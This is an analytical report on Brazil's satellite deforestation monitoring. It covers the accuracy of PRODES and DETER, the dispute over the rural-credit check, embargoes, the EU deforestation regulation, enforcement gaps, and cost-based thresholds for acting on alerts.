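Some figures in the debate exaggerate the problem. DATAGRO, an agricultural consultancy, counts 5.4 million PRODES records on rural properties up to October 2025. INPE's whole database held about 6.5 million polygons for 2001–2024, so DATAGRO's total probably includes many clearings from long before the cut-off. An expert it cites also seems to treat clearing without proof of legality as a false positive, although the rule is meant to find real clearing done without a permit.

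André Nassar, who heads Abiove, the association of Brazil's vegetable-oil industry, writes in *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização* (2026) that false positives are rare in the Amazon but recurrent in the Cerrado. He bases the first claim on experience and the second on reports from farm groups, not on measurements. The contrast is plausible because the Cerrado's savanna loses its leaves in the dry season and PRODES scored lower there in sampled tests.

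Nassar agrees with farmers that the rule gives them too little opportunity to defend themselves, and says that INPE takes too long to report on disputed polygons. But he opposes abandoning PRODES, because inspectors cannot check every farm in person. He proposes that government agencies match clearings with permits and publish the results, and that farmers get a fast way to regularise their land. Pará's grain protocol and the agreements between prosecutors and meatpackers already have such procedures. Nassar's members buy crops and need a workable way to screen suppliers, which may explain why he defends PRODES more strongly than farmers do.

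The government denies that the check is a penalty. According to Legal 500, the government told the court that PRODES provides an objective criterion for eligibility and credit risk. Illegal clearing can lead to an embargo, which reduces what a farm can sell and makes it harder for the owner to repay a loan. If the court accepts the government's argument, farmers will not be entitled to the safeguards of a penalty case, such as a hearing before the decision and the presumption of innocence.

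The risk of an embargo is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan to a farm that cleared land illegally. It is a weaker reason when the farm was listed by mistake, because an embargo should then be unlikely. It also doesn't explain why the rule exempts loans from unrestricted funds, since the risk is the same whatever the source of the money. The rule makes more sense as a condition on a public subsidy, which a government can impose without accusing anyone of an offence. Under either justification, though, a farmer can still lose a loan because of a mapping error.

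The court had not ruled on CNA's request by early November 2026, according to Legal 500. The government's lawyers say the credit resolutions are too different from the decree in the original case, and the postponement has weakened CNA's claim that the matter is urgent.

Several bills in Congress would go further than the postponement. Draft legislative decree 169/2026, by deputy Sergio Souza, would suspend the PRODES check, and DATAGRO reported six proposals of this kind. CNA helped draft Senate bill 205/2025, which would tie environmental conditions on farm credit to the Forest Code. Nassar describes a Senate bill, apparently the same one, as keeping the rule's criteria but excluding PRODES. A bill in the Chamber of Deputies would ban penalties that start from remote detection and require prior notice to the landholder. Barring the use of PRODES would stop wrongful flags, but it would also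 remove the main evidence against illegal clearing on farms that no inspector has visited.

### Cleared farms that kept their credit

The delay may also have let some farms with records of illegal clearing keep receiving subsidised loans. *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Bronoski, 2026), an investigation by the news organisation Repórter Brasil, identified such farms in Mato Grosso. Banks might have refused the loans if the check had started in January 2026 as planned, but an owner with a restoration plan or a regularisation agreement could still have qualified.

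In some cases, lenders could have learned of possible illegal clearing from enforcement records, without PRODES or the risk of error from a satellite map. In *BB e Sicredi liberaram crédito a fazenda no PI*, also for Repórter Brasil, Ojeda (2026) describes a farm in Piauí where the enforcement agency Ibama had reported illegal clearing. The farmer Ibama had cited received two loans totalling 7.9 million reais, and his wife received another of 600,000 reais.

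Estimates of how much credit goes to cleared farms vary widely:

| Source | Period of lending | What counts as a problem | Credit involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Policy Initiative | 2020–2024 | Any clearing on the property after 2009 | 36% of subsidised credit |
| MapBiomas | 2019–2025 | Alerts for clearing or degradation on the property | 92.4 billion reais, about 15% of public rural credit |
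| Federal audit court | 2021–2024 | Strong signs of environmental irregularity | 29.7 billion reais |

Climate Policy Initiative counts clearing from as early as 2010, which probably explains much of its higher share. Gazeta Digital's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi para as áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026) reports the MapBiomas figure, which covers 831,000 loans. MapBiomas does not judge whether clearing was legal, so its total includes loans to lawful farmers. The audit court's figure, reported by Brasil 247, comes closest to measuring illegal activity, but it counts signs of irregularity rather than proven violations.

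Banks have cancelled far less. *Bancos cortam R$ 50 mi de crédito subsidiado ao agro* (Wisentainer, 2026) reports cuts of about 50 million reais over illegal clearing and slave labour, based on figures that the central bank began publishing at Repórter Brasil's request. Some lenders also run their own checks. A speaker at a hearing in Brazil's Senate said that the development bank BNDES had refused about 58 loan applications because of satellite alerts. The alerts covered 948 hectares of clearing in 14 states, or about 16 hectares per application. In most cases, a boundary error could not explain an area that large. The figures do not include the number of applicants who had permits.

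### Getting INPE to correct a polygon

A landholder who disputes a polygon has to register on INPE's website and submit the farm's CAR number and the polygon's 36-character identifier. Photographs and technical reports are optional but can help. Each farm needs a separate request, and INPE rejects incomplete ones. INPE's analysts then re-examine the images and reply within 60 days. If they find an error, INPE corrects the official data by the next release.

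Sixty days is a long wait for a farmer who needs a loan before planting. If the farmer files a request on 1 August, INPE may not answer until 30 September. If INPE then waits for the yearly results, which came out on 16 October in 2026, the farm could still be on the list when planting begins. INPE's reply may persuade the bank to lend sooner, but the bank has no deadline for considering it. Suspending the refusal while INPE reviews a properly documented complaint would protect lawful farmers, but it would also give others a reason to file weak complaints.

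By 2024, landholders had contested 683 of the 6,502,535 polygons that PRODES had mapped since 2001, or about 0.01%, according to INPE. INPE removed 2.48% of the contested polygons (about 17), changed the date of 43% (about 294) and left 26.06% (about 178) unchanged. The other 28% presumably had different corrections, such as a redrawn outline.

INPE presents the small number of complaints and removals as evidence of quality, but it removed or redated at least 45% of the contested polygons. A new date can matter as much as a removal to a farmer whose land was cleared close to a legal cut-off date. INPE does not report how many of the new dates moved a clearing from one side of a cut-off to the other.

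### Why few complaints do not prove few errors

The number of complaints depends on how many landholders notice an error and think it worth contesting, as well as on how many errors there are:

$$errors \approx \frac{complaints\ that\ INPE\ upheld}{share\ of\ errors\ that\ people\ contest}$$

The removals and new dates add up to about 311 upheld complaints, but we can't tell from the complaints how many errors of these kinds PRODES contains, because we don't know what share of them landholders contested. If they contested every error, there would be only about 311. If they contested one in a hundred, there would be about 31,000, or 0.5% of all polygons, and if they contested one in a thousand, about 311,000, or nearly 5%.

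Landholders had little reason to complain before 2025. The credit rule did not yet apply, and many of the polygons marked clearing from before its cut-off. A farmer who neither needed a loan nor sold to a buyer that checked PRODES might never have looked at the map. Smallholders are also less likely to have the software and technical help to find a polygon's identifier. The credit rule gives many more people a reason to check, so complaints will probably rise when the rule returns, even if the map's accuracy stays the same.

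The 45% correction rate is also weak evidence of how common errors are among the millions of polygons that nobody contested, because people who complain have usually found something that looks wrong.

A random sample of the ministry's list would give a much better answer. Analysts could draw 400 listed farms, for example, and check each one for a false detection, a wrong date, a boundary error and a valid permit. If 40 turned out to be lawful, the estimated share of lawful farms on the list would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The results would also show whether the government should spend more on mapping, surveying boundaries or digitising permits. Analysts could do this before January 2027, when the rule takes effect again for the largest farms.

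### Embargoes based on satellite images

An embargo is more serious than a credit flag because it forbids the use of the land. Ibama can impose one without a visit, by comparing satellite images with the land register and available permits. According to Sampi, Ibama embargoed more than 18,000 square kilometres in four years and issued more than 15,000 infraction notices. The total doesn't separate remote embargoes from those that followed a visit, and it comes without an error rate. If 1% of that area had been embargoed wrongly, the errors would cover more than 18,000 hectares.

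Satellite evidence is stronger for an embargo than for a fine. An image can show that vegetation disappeared from an area, but it seldom shows who removed it. In 2019, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held that an administrative fine for environmental damage requires the person fined to be at fault. An owner whose land was cleared by a neighbour or trespasser can therefore have a good defence against a fine, even if the map of the clearing is correct. By contrast, the same court held in 2018 that civil duties to restore land pass to later owners, and that judges can shift the burden of proof to the defendant in suits over environmental damage.

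Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has allowed cases built largely from satellite data to proceed. In the Amazônia Protege project, which began in 2017, federal prosecutors compared large clearings mapped by PRODES with land registers and sued the people registered for that land. Where they found no name, they sued unidentified defendants and gave public notice. Lower courts dismissed some of these suits, but in November 2020 the Superior Court ruled that they could go ahead. In 2021, the National Council of Justice recommended that judges use satellite data as evidence in environmental cases. Neither decision makes a mapped clearing conclusive proof, and a defendant can still contest its date, its outline or the name in the register.

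Removing an embargo can be harder than correcting PRODES. Nassar says bureaucratic delays often prevent landholders from getting one lifted even after they have resolved the problem. In its proposal, the finance ministry acknowledges that one cause is that a state agency must first analyse the farm's CAR entry. The credit rules therefore allow loans until 30 June 2027 to owners of embargoed farms who can show they are actively regularising the land while their CAR entry awaits analysis. Another exception allows loans solely to restore the embargoed area, if the owner has paid the related fines.

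Sampi reports that Congress is advancing a bill to reduce Ibama's power to act on satellite images. Requiring a visit before every embargo would catch many false detections, but illegal clearing could continue while inspectors travelled to remote farms. A short temporary embargo, followed by a prompt review of the farmer's evidence, would reduce the harm from errors without delaying enforcement. This would work only if agencies had enough staff to review the evidence on time.

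### The European Union's regulation

A Brazilian farm can pass the credit check and still lose buyers, because other rules use different dates and minimum areas. Almeida and colleagues list them:

| Rule | Clearing counts if it happened after | Area that triggers a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between prosecutors and meatpackers | 22 July 2008 | Over 6.25 ha in the Amazon, 1 ha elsewhere |
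| Rural credit | 31 July 2019 | Over 6.25, 5 or 2 ha, depending on the biome |
| EU deforestation regulation | 31 December 2020 | 0.5 ha |

For example, a rancher who cleared three hectares of Cerrado in 2021 is below the credit limit but above the meatpackers' limit. If the vegetation was forest under the EU definition, cattle from that land also cannot be sold in the EU. A Brazilian permit would satisfy the bank but not the EU, which excludes products from land deforested after 2020 even if the clearing was legal locally.

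The EU has postponed the regulation too. INPE's guide gives 30 December 2026 as its effective date. Under the amendment the EU adopted in December 2025, this date applies to large and medium-sized companies, while most small and very small businesses have until 30 June 2027.

The regulation penalises companies that sell non-compliant goods in the EU, not the growers. A coffee or cocoa farmer in Ethiopia or Côte d'Ivoire who is wrongly flagged is therefore more likely to lose a buyer than to receive a legal notice. The error also tends to come from a different source, the 2020 forest map, which labels some shaded farms as forest.

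Suppose an importer uses a deforestation map to screen 1,000 coffee plots, and farmers cleared 20 of them from forest after 2020. The map correctly flags 18 of those 20, but it also flags 15% of the other 980, or 147 plots. Of the 165 flagged plots, 89% are lawful. If checking a plot costs €40 and each plot earns the importer €25 a year in profit, dropping all 165 is cheaper in the first year than checking them. A large ranch would be worth the cost of a check, so smallholders are more likely to lose their buyer over the same error.

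Imprecise locations add to the risk. The regulation lets growers of most crops describe a plot of up to four hectares with a single point instead of a boundary. A square half-hectare plot is 71 metres wide, so a position error of 50 metres can move a point at the plot's centre into a neighbouring forest. Mapping the boundary would make such a mistake easier to notice.

Growers can protect themselves by gathering evidence before a buyer asks for it. Dated photographs, old sales records and high-resolution images from before 2021 can show that a farm already existed. A cooperative can collect these for all its members for less per plot than an importer would spend investigating one flag at a time. The evidence helps only if importers agree to review it before they drop a supplier.

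## How missed clearing escapes enforcement, and where to set the threshold

A landholder who is wrongly flagged has a reason to complain, but hardly anyone reports a clearing that the map missed. Illegal clearing can go unrecorded because it is too small, the system does not cover that kind of vegetation, or interpreters find it too late. Agencies also take no action on many clearings that satellites detect.

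### Clearings below the minimum area

A minimum mapping area excludes small clearings even if the detection method makes no errors. Suppose 1,000 hectares are cleared in a district, half on ten ranches of 50 hectares each and half in 250 plots of two hectares each. A map with a 6.25-hectare minimum records only the ranches, so its recall by area is 50% at best.

Almeida and colleagues advise against using INPE's separate file of smaller Amazon clearings to judge whether a farm complies with environmental rules. An owner can therefore clear 30 hectares of forest in five separate six-hectare patches, and none of it will appear in the layer that INPE tells banks and buyers to check unless the patches later grow together.

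Ibama can still act on such patches, because DETER's minimum patch size is 3 hectares and Brazilian law requires a permit for clearing native vegetation. A buyer who relies on PRODES alone would not see them.

The loss is greater where farms are small. Ethiopian coffee parcels, typically under half a hectare, would disappear from a map with PRODES's minimum. Lowering the minimum, though, gives an agency more false detections to check, because a few misclassified pixels are enough to create a small polygon.

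### Vegetation outside the map

For most of its history, PRODES covered only forest in the Amazon. About 279,000 square kilometres of the biome, or 6.6%, is savanna, grassland and other open vegetation, and INPE began publishing losses there only in 2023. *Unaccounted for nonforest vegetation loss in the Brazilian Amazon* (Messias, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) adapted the PRODES method to this land and mapped it back to 2000. By 2022, people had cleared about 29,000 square kilometres of it, or 10.5%, more than half of that since 2000. Savannas lost the largest share, 13.3%.

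Forest protection may have pushed some clearing onto this land. In the state of Amapá, 72% of the mainly forested land is protected, but only 9.2% of the savanna is. By 2022, Amapá had lost 7.3% of its non-forest vegetation and 2.8% of its forest, and it was the only state that had lost a larger share of its non-forest vegetation than of its forest. Messias and colleagues suggest that this may be because clearing was displaced from forest. New roads, cheap land and locally adapted soybeans could also have drawn farmers to the savannas of the northern Amazon.

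The yearly figures give the displacement theory only weak support. Forest and savanna loss both fell after 2004, whereas savanna loss should have risen if farmers had simply moved there from forest. The two series have a rank correlation of 0.87, which points to shared causes such as crop prices. From 2014 to 2022, open vegetation lost a larger share than forest in most years, but the difference over the whole period was not statistically significant.

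Inspectors also lacked DETER alerts for this vegetation until August 2023. A similar gap remains in the alerts MapBiomas collects for the Pampa, in southern Brazil, where most of the native vegetation is grassland but the detection systems are calibrated for forest. MapBiomas' *RAD2025*, the summary of its annual deforestation report, therefore attributes the 34% fall in recorded Pampa clearing in 2025 mainly to forested areas. Grassland clearing could have risen that year without appearing in the total.

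### Clearing found too late

A clearing that PRODES misses in its first year can permanently escape compliance checks. Interpreters who find it later label it as residue, and Almeida and colleagues advise against using residue to judge a farm because the date of the clearing is uncertain. INPE also doesn't review residue polygons on request, so if a bank rejected a landholder because of one, the landholder could not contest it through the usual channel.

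But archived images can often narrow down the date. In an example from INPE's guide, forest was still standing in the 2020 image, and the clearing was visible in the 2021 image but nobody mapped it, so the owner must have cleared the land between the two. That is about as precise as the date of any other PRODES clearing, and if the 2020 image is from the dry season, it also places the clearing after the credit rule's cut-off of 31 July 2019. INPE could publish such date ranges and accept requests to review them. Excluding all residue protects landholders from wrongly dated polygons, but it also exempts some who broke the law.

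Late detection also weakens penalties. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, explain that officers who arrive while felling is still under way can seize or destroy tractors. Offenders seldom leave expensive machines behind when they finish, and Brazil collects few of its environmental fines. PRODES is a yearly map, so it is too slow to help officers reach offenders during felling.

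DETER is much faster, but cloud can delay it. *Decline in deforestation alerts highlights the impact of public policies* (Subtil, 2026) reports that the area of Cerrado alerts was 5.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, and that INPE thought heavy cloud might have hindered monitoring that month. The fall is small enough that cloud alone could explain it.

### Does detection reduce clearing?

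The best evidence that DETER changed behaviour comes from cases where cloud kept it from detecting clearing. Simply comparing places with many and few inspections is misleading, because Ibama sends inspectors where people are clearing forest. When Assunção and colleagues made that comparison, fines appeared to have no effect on deforestation.

They needed something that changed enforcement without otherwise affecting clearing. DETER issued no alerts for land under cloud, so inspectors were less likely to go there even if people were felling trees. The economists used this as a natural experiment across 521 Amazon municipalities from 2006 to 2016. They first estimated how cloud cover *C* affected the number of deforestation fines *F* in municipality *i* and year *t*:

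$$F_{i,t} = \beta C_{i,t} + controls + a_i + b_t$$

The term *a<sub>i</sub>* accounts for lasting differences between municipalities, such as soil, and *b<sub>t</sub>* for changes that affected the whole Amazon in a given year. The controls include rainfall, temperature, farm prices and the area that PRODES could not observe. They then estimated how the fines predicted from cloud affected clearing *D* in the following year:

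$$D_{i,t} = \delta \hat{F}_{i,t-1} + controls + c_i + d_t$$

The terms *c<sub>i</sub>* and *d<sub>t</sub>* serve the same purpose as *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>t</sub>*. Clearing is measured on a nearly logarithmic scale, so *δ* is roughly the proportional change in clearing for each additional fine.

An increase of ten percentage points in cloud cover reduced fines by 5.6% in the same year. Fines had no significant relationship with the following year's cloud cover, as expected if cloud affects enforcement by blocking alerts. Each additional fine reduced the next year's clearing by about 5%. The average municipality received 10.5 fines a year, so about five more, a 50% increase, would reduce clearing by about 25%.

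This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval, based on the published standard error, that runs from a reduction of about 2% to about 50%. The economists tried four ways of scaling clearing and call the effect significant in all of them, but in two it is significant only at the 10% level. Cloud is also a fairly weak predictor of fines. Its F-statistic, the usual measure of a predictor's strength, was 10.11. That is just above the traditional minimum of 10, but many econometricians now recommend a much higher minimum.

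The method also assumes that, once the controls are included, cloud affects clearing only through enforcement. This assumption could fail if cloudy weather makes felling or burning harder in ways the rainfall and temperature data do not capture. The study cannot separate two possible effects of enforcement, people's fear of being caught and the loss of equipment they need.

The economists also simulated what would have happened between 2007 and 2016 under weaker enforcement:

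| Scenario | Forest cleared, 2007–2016 |
|---|---|
| Observed | 69,500 km² |
| Fines stay at their average before DETER | 279,000 km² |
| No monitoring or enforcement | 338,000 km² |

The last figure is equivalent to 33,800 square kilometres a year. The highest yearly rate PRODES has recorded is about 29,000, in 1995, so the simulation probably extrapolates too far beyond the data.

Earlier versions of the study offer evidence against two common objections to enforcement, that it merely moves clearing elsewhere and that it harms farming. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, a working-paper version, reports that displacement to neighbouring areas did not drive the results. In another early version, Assunção and colleagues found no effect on municipal farm output.

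Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) used cloud cover in the same way and found that DETER-based enforcement reduced homicides in the Amazon. Their result supports the idea that inspectors' presence matters, but it relies on the same natural experiment and so shares some of its weaknesses.

The study is also limited by its clearing data from PRODES, which leaves out clearings under 6.25 hectares and the felling of regrowth. Regrowth covered 23% of cleared Amazon land in the official survey that the economists cite. If landholders responded to DETER by clearing smaller patches or old regrowth, the study would count this as a fall in deforestation.

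### Did clearings become smaller?

In the decade after DETER began, large clearings in the Amazon declined more than small ones, so small ones made up a growing share of the total. One explanation is that people were avoiding detection. The first version of DETER used 250-metre pixels and could reliably find only clearings of about 25 hectares or more, so several smaller clearings were less likely to prompt an inspection than one large one.

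The share of small clearings could also have grown without anyone changing how they clear land. Suppose large ranches clear 10,000 hectares a year and smallholders clear 3,000. If enforcement reduces the ranches' clearing to 2,000 hectares, the smallholders' share rises from 23% to 60%, although they clear the same area as before. Agreements with soybean traders and meatpackers may have had a similar effect because they put more pressure on large commercial farms. Older frontier areas also had fewer large blocks of accessible forest left to clear.

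The sizes of individual clearings could help separate these explanations. If people were avoiding detection, clearings just under 25 hectares should be unusually common, and some owners who used to clear large areas should have switched to clearing several small ones. This cluster should also have moved or disappeared once DETER began using finer images. If only the mix of landholders changed, the number of small clearings should have stayed about the same while large ones became rarer.

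More recent figures show no steady decline in average alert size. The totals in MapBiomas' annual deforestation report, *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026), give averages of 21.7 hectares per alert in 2019, 26.4 in 2022 and 21.3 in 2025. These averages cover the whole country and several detection systems, so they cannot rule out avoidance in particular places.

### Detected clearing without a response

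An agency can catch illegal clearing only if a system detects it and someone then responds:

$$share\ of\ clearing\ acted\ on = recall \times response\ rate$$

If a system detects 80% of illegal clearing and agencies act on half of what it detects, they act on 40% of all illegal clearing. Raising the detection rate to 90% would increase this to 45%, while raising the response rate to 75% would increase it to 60%.

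MapBiomas checks alerts against high-resolution images, then looks for permits and for enforcement action, such as embargoes and infraction notices, at the same place. The share of cleared area with a permit or enforcement action rose from 5% in its report for 2019 to 65% in its report for 2025. These figures include permits, although people often cite them as a measure of enforcement. Between 2019 and 2025, enforcement action overlapped with 42% of the cleared area and permits with 29%.

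The two percentages are also hard to compare. According to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation declines as Brazil reduces forest loss nationwide* (2026), the 5% covers clearing in 2019, but the 65% covers all clearing from 2019 to 2025. Some of the increase may therefore come from action on old clearings, which can still punish the offender but can't save the forest.

The last column of the table below shows how much of the clearing without a recorded permit was subject to any enforcement action. It is calculated from MapBiomas's areas.

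| State | Cleared area with a permit | Cleared area with enforcement action | Enforcement action, as a share of clearing without a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonas | 0.3% | 82.4% | 82% |
| Mato Grosso | 34.3% | 62.6% | 79% |
| Pará | 1.3% | 56.4% | 56% |
| Piauí | 54.2% | 36.0% | 35% |
| Tocantins | 68.6% | 14.7% | 17% |
| Bahia | 57.0% | 14.5% | 11% |
| Maranhão | 40.8% | 12.7% | 10% |
| Brazil | 29.2% | 42.0% | 50% |

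Maranhão had the largest cleared area of any state in 2025, yet since 2019 enforcement has reached only about a tenth of the clearing there that had no recorded permit. Better satellite detection would help little there. If enforcement acts on 10% of detected clearing, raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase the share of all clearing acted on from 8% to 10%. Keeping recall at 80% and acting on 50% of detected clearing would increase that share to 40%.

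These percentages are approximate. Some permits are missing from the databases, so part of the clearing in the last column may be lawful. A permit doesn't prove that clearing was legal either, because an owner may clear beyond the permit's limits or inside a reserve that the farm must keep. According to MapBiomas, only about 5% of the area cleared between 2019 and 2025 showed no sign of irregularity, compared with the 29% that had permits.

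Missed clearing also makes the official response look better than it is, because MapBiomas counts only the clearing its systems detect. The Pampa has the highest share of cleared area with a permit or enforcement action, at 76%, but the total cleared area leaves out most grassland clearing.

Federal inspectors cannot visit every alert. From August 2024 to July 2025, Ibama issued 3,976 infraction notices and embargoed more than 5,000 square kilometres, according to Brasil de Fato (2025). MapBiomas published about 46,000 alerts for 2025. State agencies also act on alerts, and one notice can cover several of them, but Ibama still has to choose which alerts to pursue.

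### Deriving the threshold

An agency can decide whether to act on an alert by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the clearing is real, *C<sub>FP</sub>* the cost of acting wrongly and *C<sub>FN</sub>* the cost of missing a real clearing. If the agency acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C<sub>FP</sub>*. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *pC<sub>FN</sub>*. Acting is better when

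$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a wrongful embargo costs four times as much as a missed clearing, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the action is an image review that costs a twentieth of a missed clearing, the threshold is 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 0.05. (The agency pays for the review even when the clearing is real. Including that cost makes the threshold exactly 0.05, assuming the review always gives the right answer.)

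How to weigh a wrongful embargo against a missed clearing is partly a political choice. A farmer who loses a season's income will consider a wrongful embargo more harmful than will someone whose water supply depends on the forest. If reasonable estimates of the harm from a wrongful embargo range from two to nine times the harm from a missed clearing, the threshold ranges from 0.67 to 0.90. If a government publishes the ratio it uses, people can debate it directly.

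For an embargo, *p* has to be the probability of illegal clearing, which also depends on permits. Suppose a model is 95% sure that someone cleared a piece of land in Amazonas. Permits cover 0.3% of the cleared area in that state. If that share applies to this alert, and clearing without a permit is illegal, the probability of illegal clearing is still about 0.95. In Tocantins, where permits cover 69% of the cleared area, it would be about 0.3. The same alert would pass the embargo threshold in Amazonas but justify only a permit check in Tocantins.

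The formula also assumes that the agency can act on every alert above the threshold. If it has inspectors for only 100 of 400 such alerts, it should first visit the places where it could prevent the most damage. An alert with a 60% probability next to 500 hectares of standing forest may deserve a visit more than one with a 95% probability on a five-hectare plot that has already been cleared.

### Staged action

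A single threshold forces an agency to choose between many wrongful embargoes and many missed clearings. Cheap checks allow it to investigate doubtful alerts before it punishes anyone. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 alerts for clearing that would be illegal if real, with accurate probabilities:

| Probability | Alerts | Real clearings | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 10 |
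| 0.60 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 50 | 450 |

If the agency embargoes farms with alerts above 0.80 and ignores other alerts, it wrongly embargoes 10 farms and misses 230 clearings. If a missed clearing counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful embargo as four, the total harm is 270. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would reduce missed clearings to 50 but increase wrongful embargoes to 130, raising the total harm to 570.

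Now suppose that interpreters review the 800 doubtful alerts, at 0.05 units each. They confirm 90% of real clearings and mistakenly confirm 5% of false detections. A confirmation therefore multiplies the odds of real clearing by 0.90/0.05, or 18:

$$\frac{p_{after}}{1-p_{after}} = 18 \times \frac{p_{before}}{1-p_{before}}$$

If an alert has a 0.60 probability of being real clearing, an interpreter's confirmation raises it to 0.96, which is enough for an embargo. An alert that starts at 0.10 rises only to 0.67 after confirmation, which is too low for an embargo but high enough for a site visit if a visit costs half a unit. About 68 alerts would need a visit.

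If inspectors on the ground always reach the right answer, the agency wrongly embargoes 16 farms and misses 23 clearings. Including the reviews and visits, the total cost is about 161 units, compared with 270 for the single threshold. Staging works less well when clearing is fast, because the owner can keep clearing while the agency checks. The review therefore needs to finish within days, and the most urgent alerts may justify going straight to a visit.

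### When the probabilities are wrong

Distribution shift can undermine this rule even if the agency has chosen the costs well, because it can make the stated probabilities wrong. When only the rate of clearing changes, an analyst can correct the probability:

$$\frac{p_{new}}{1-p_{new}} = \frac{p_{old}}{1-p_{old}} \times \frac{\pi_{new}/(1-\pi_{new})}{\pi_{old}/(1-\pi_{old})}$$

*π* is the share of land newly cleared in each place. In the earlier example, people had cleared 10% of the land along the new road and 0.1% of the reserve. If an alert along the road has a 0.90 probability of being right, an alert from the same image in the reserve has a probability of only about 0.075.

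An agency that relied on the stated probability of 0.90 would impose an embargo with an expected cost of 3.7 units, although ignoring the alert would have an expected cost of only 0.075. A review would still be worthwhile, because 0.075 is above its threshold of 0.05. Staged action therefore limits the damage from overconfident models, as long as a high score alone cannot trigger an embargo.

The formula does not work when a drought or a new sensor changes what standing or cleared forest looks like. The model could give leafless trees a score of 0.90 wherever they occur, and the analyst would need new labels to find out how many of those alerts were real.

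Shift can also make scores too low. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.02 to an unfamiliar kind of clearing, and 10% of the land with that score has been cleared. The land should go to review, but its score is below the threshold, so nobody looks at it. Only a sample of land without alerts, like the one described earlier, would reveal the problem.

Where the agency has local labels, it can replace the model's probability with a measured one. For example, if it checks 150 randomly chosen alerts with scores around 0.90 and 105 are real, the local probability is 0.70, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Even the upper end of that range, about 0.77, is below the 0.80 needed for an embargo, so the agency should send such alerts to a reviewer or an inspector first.
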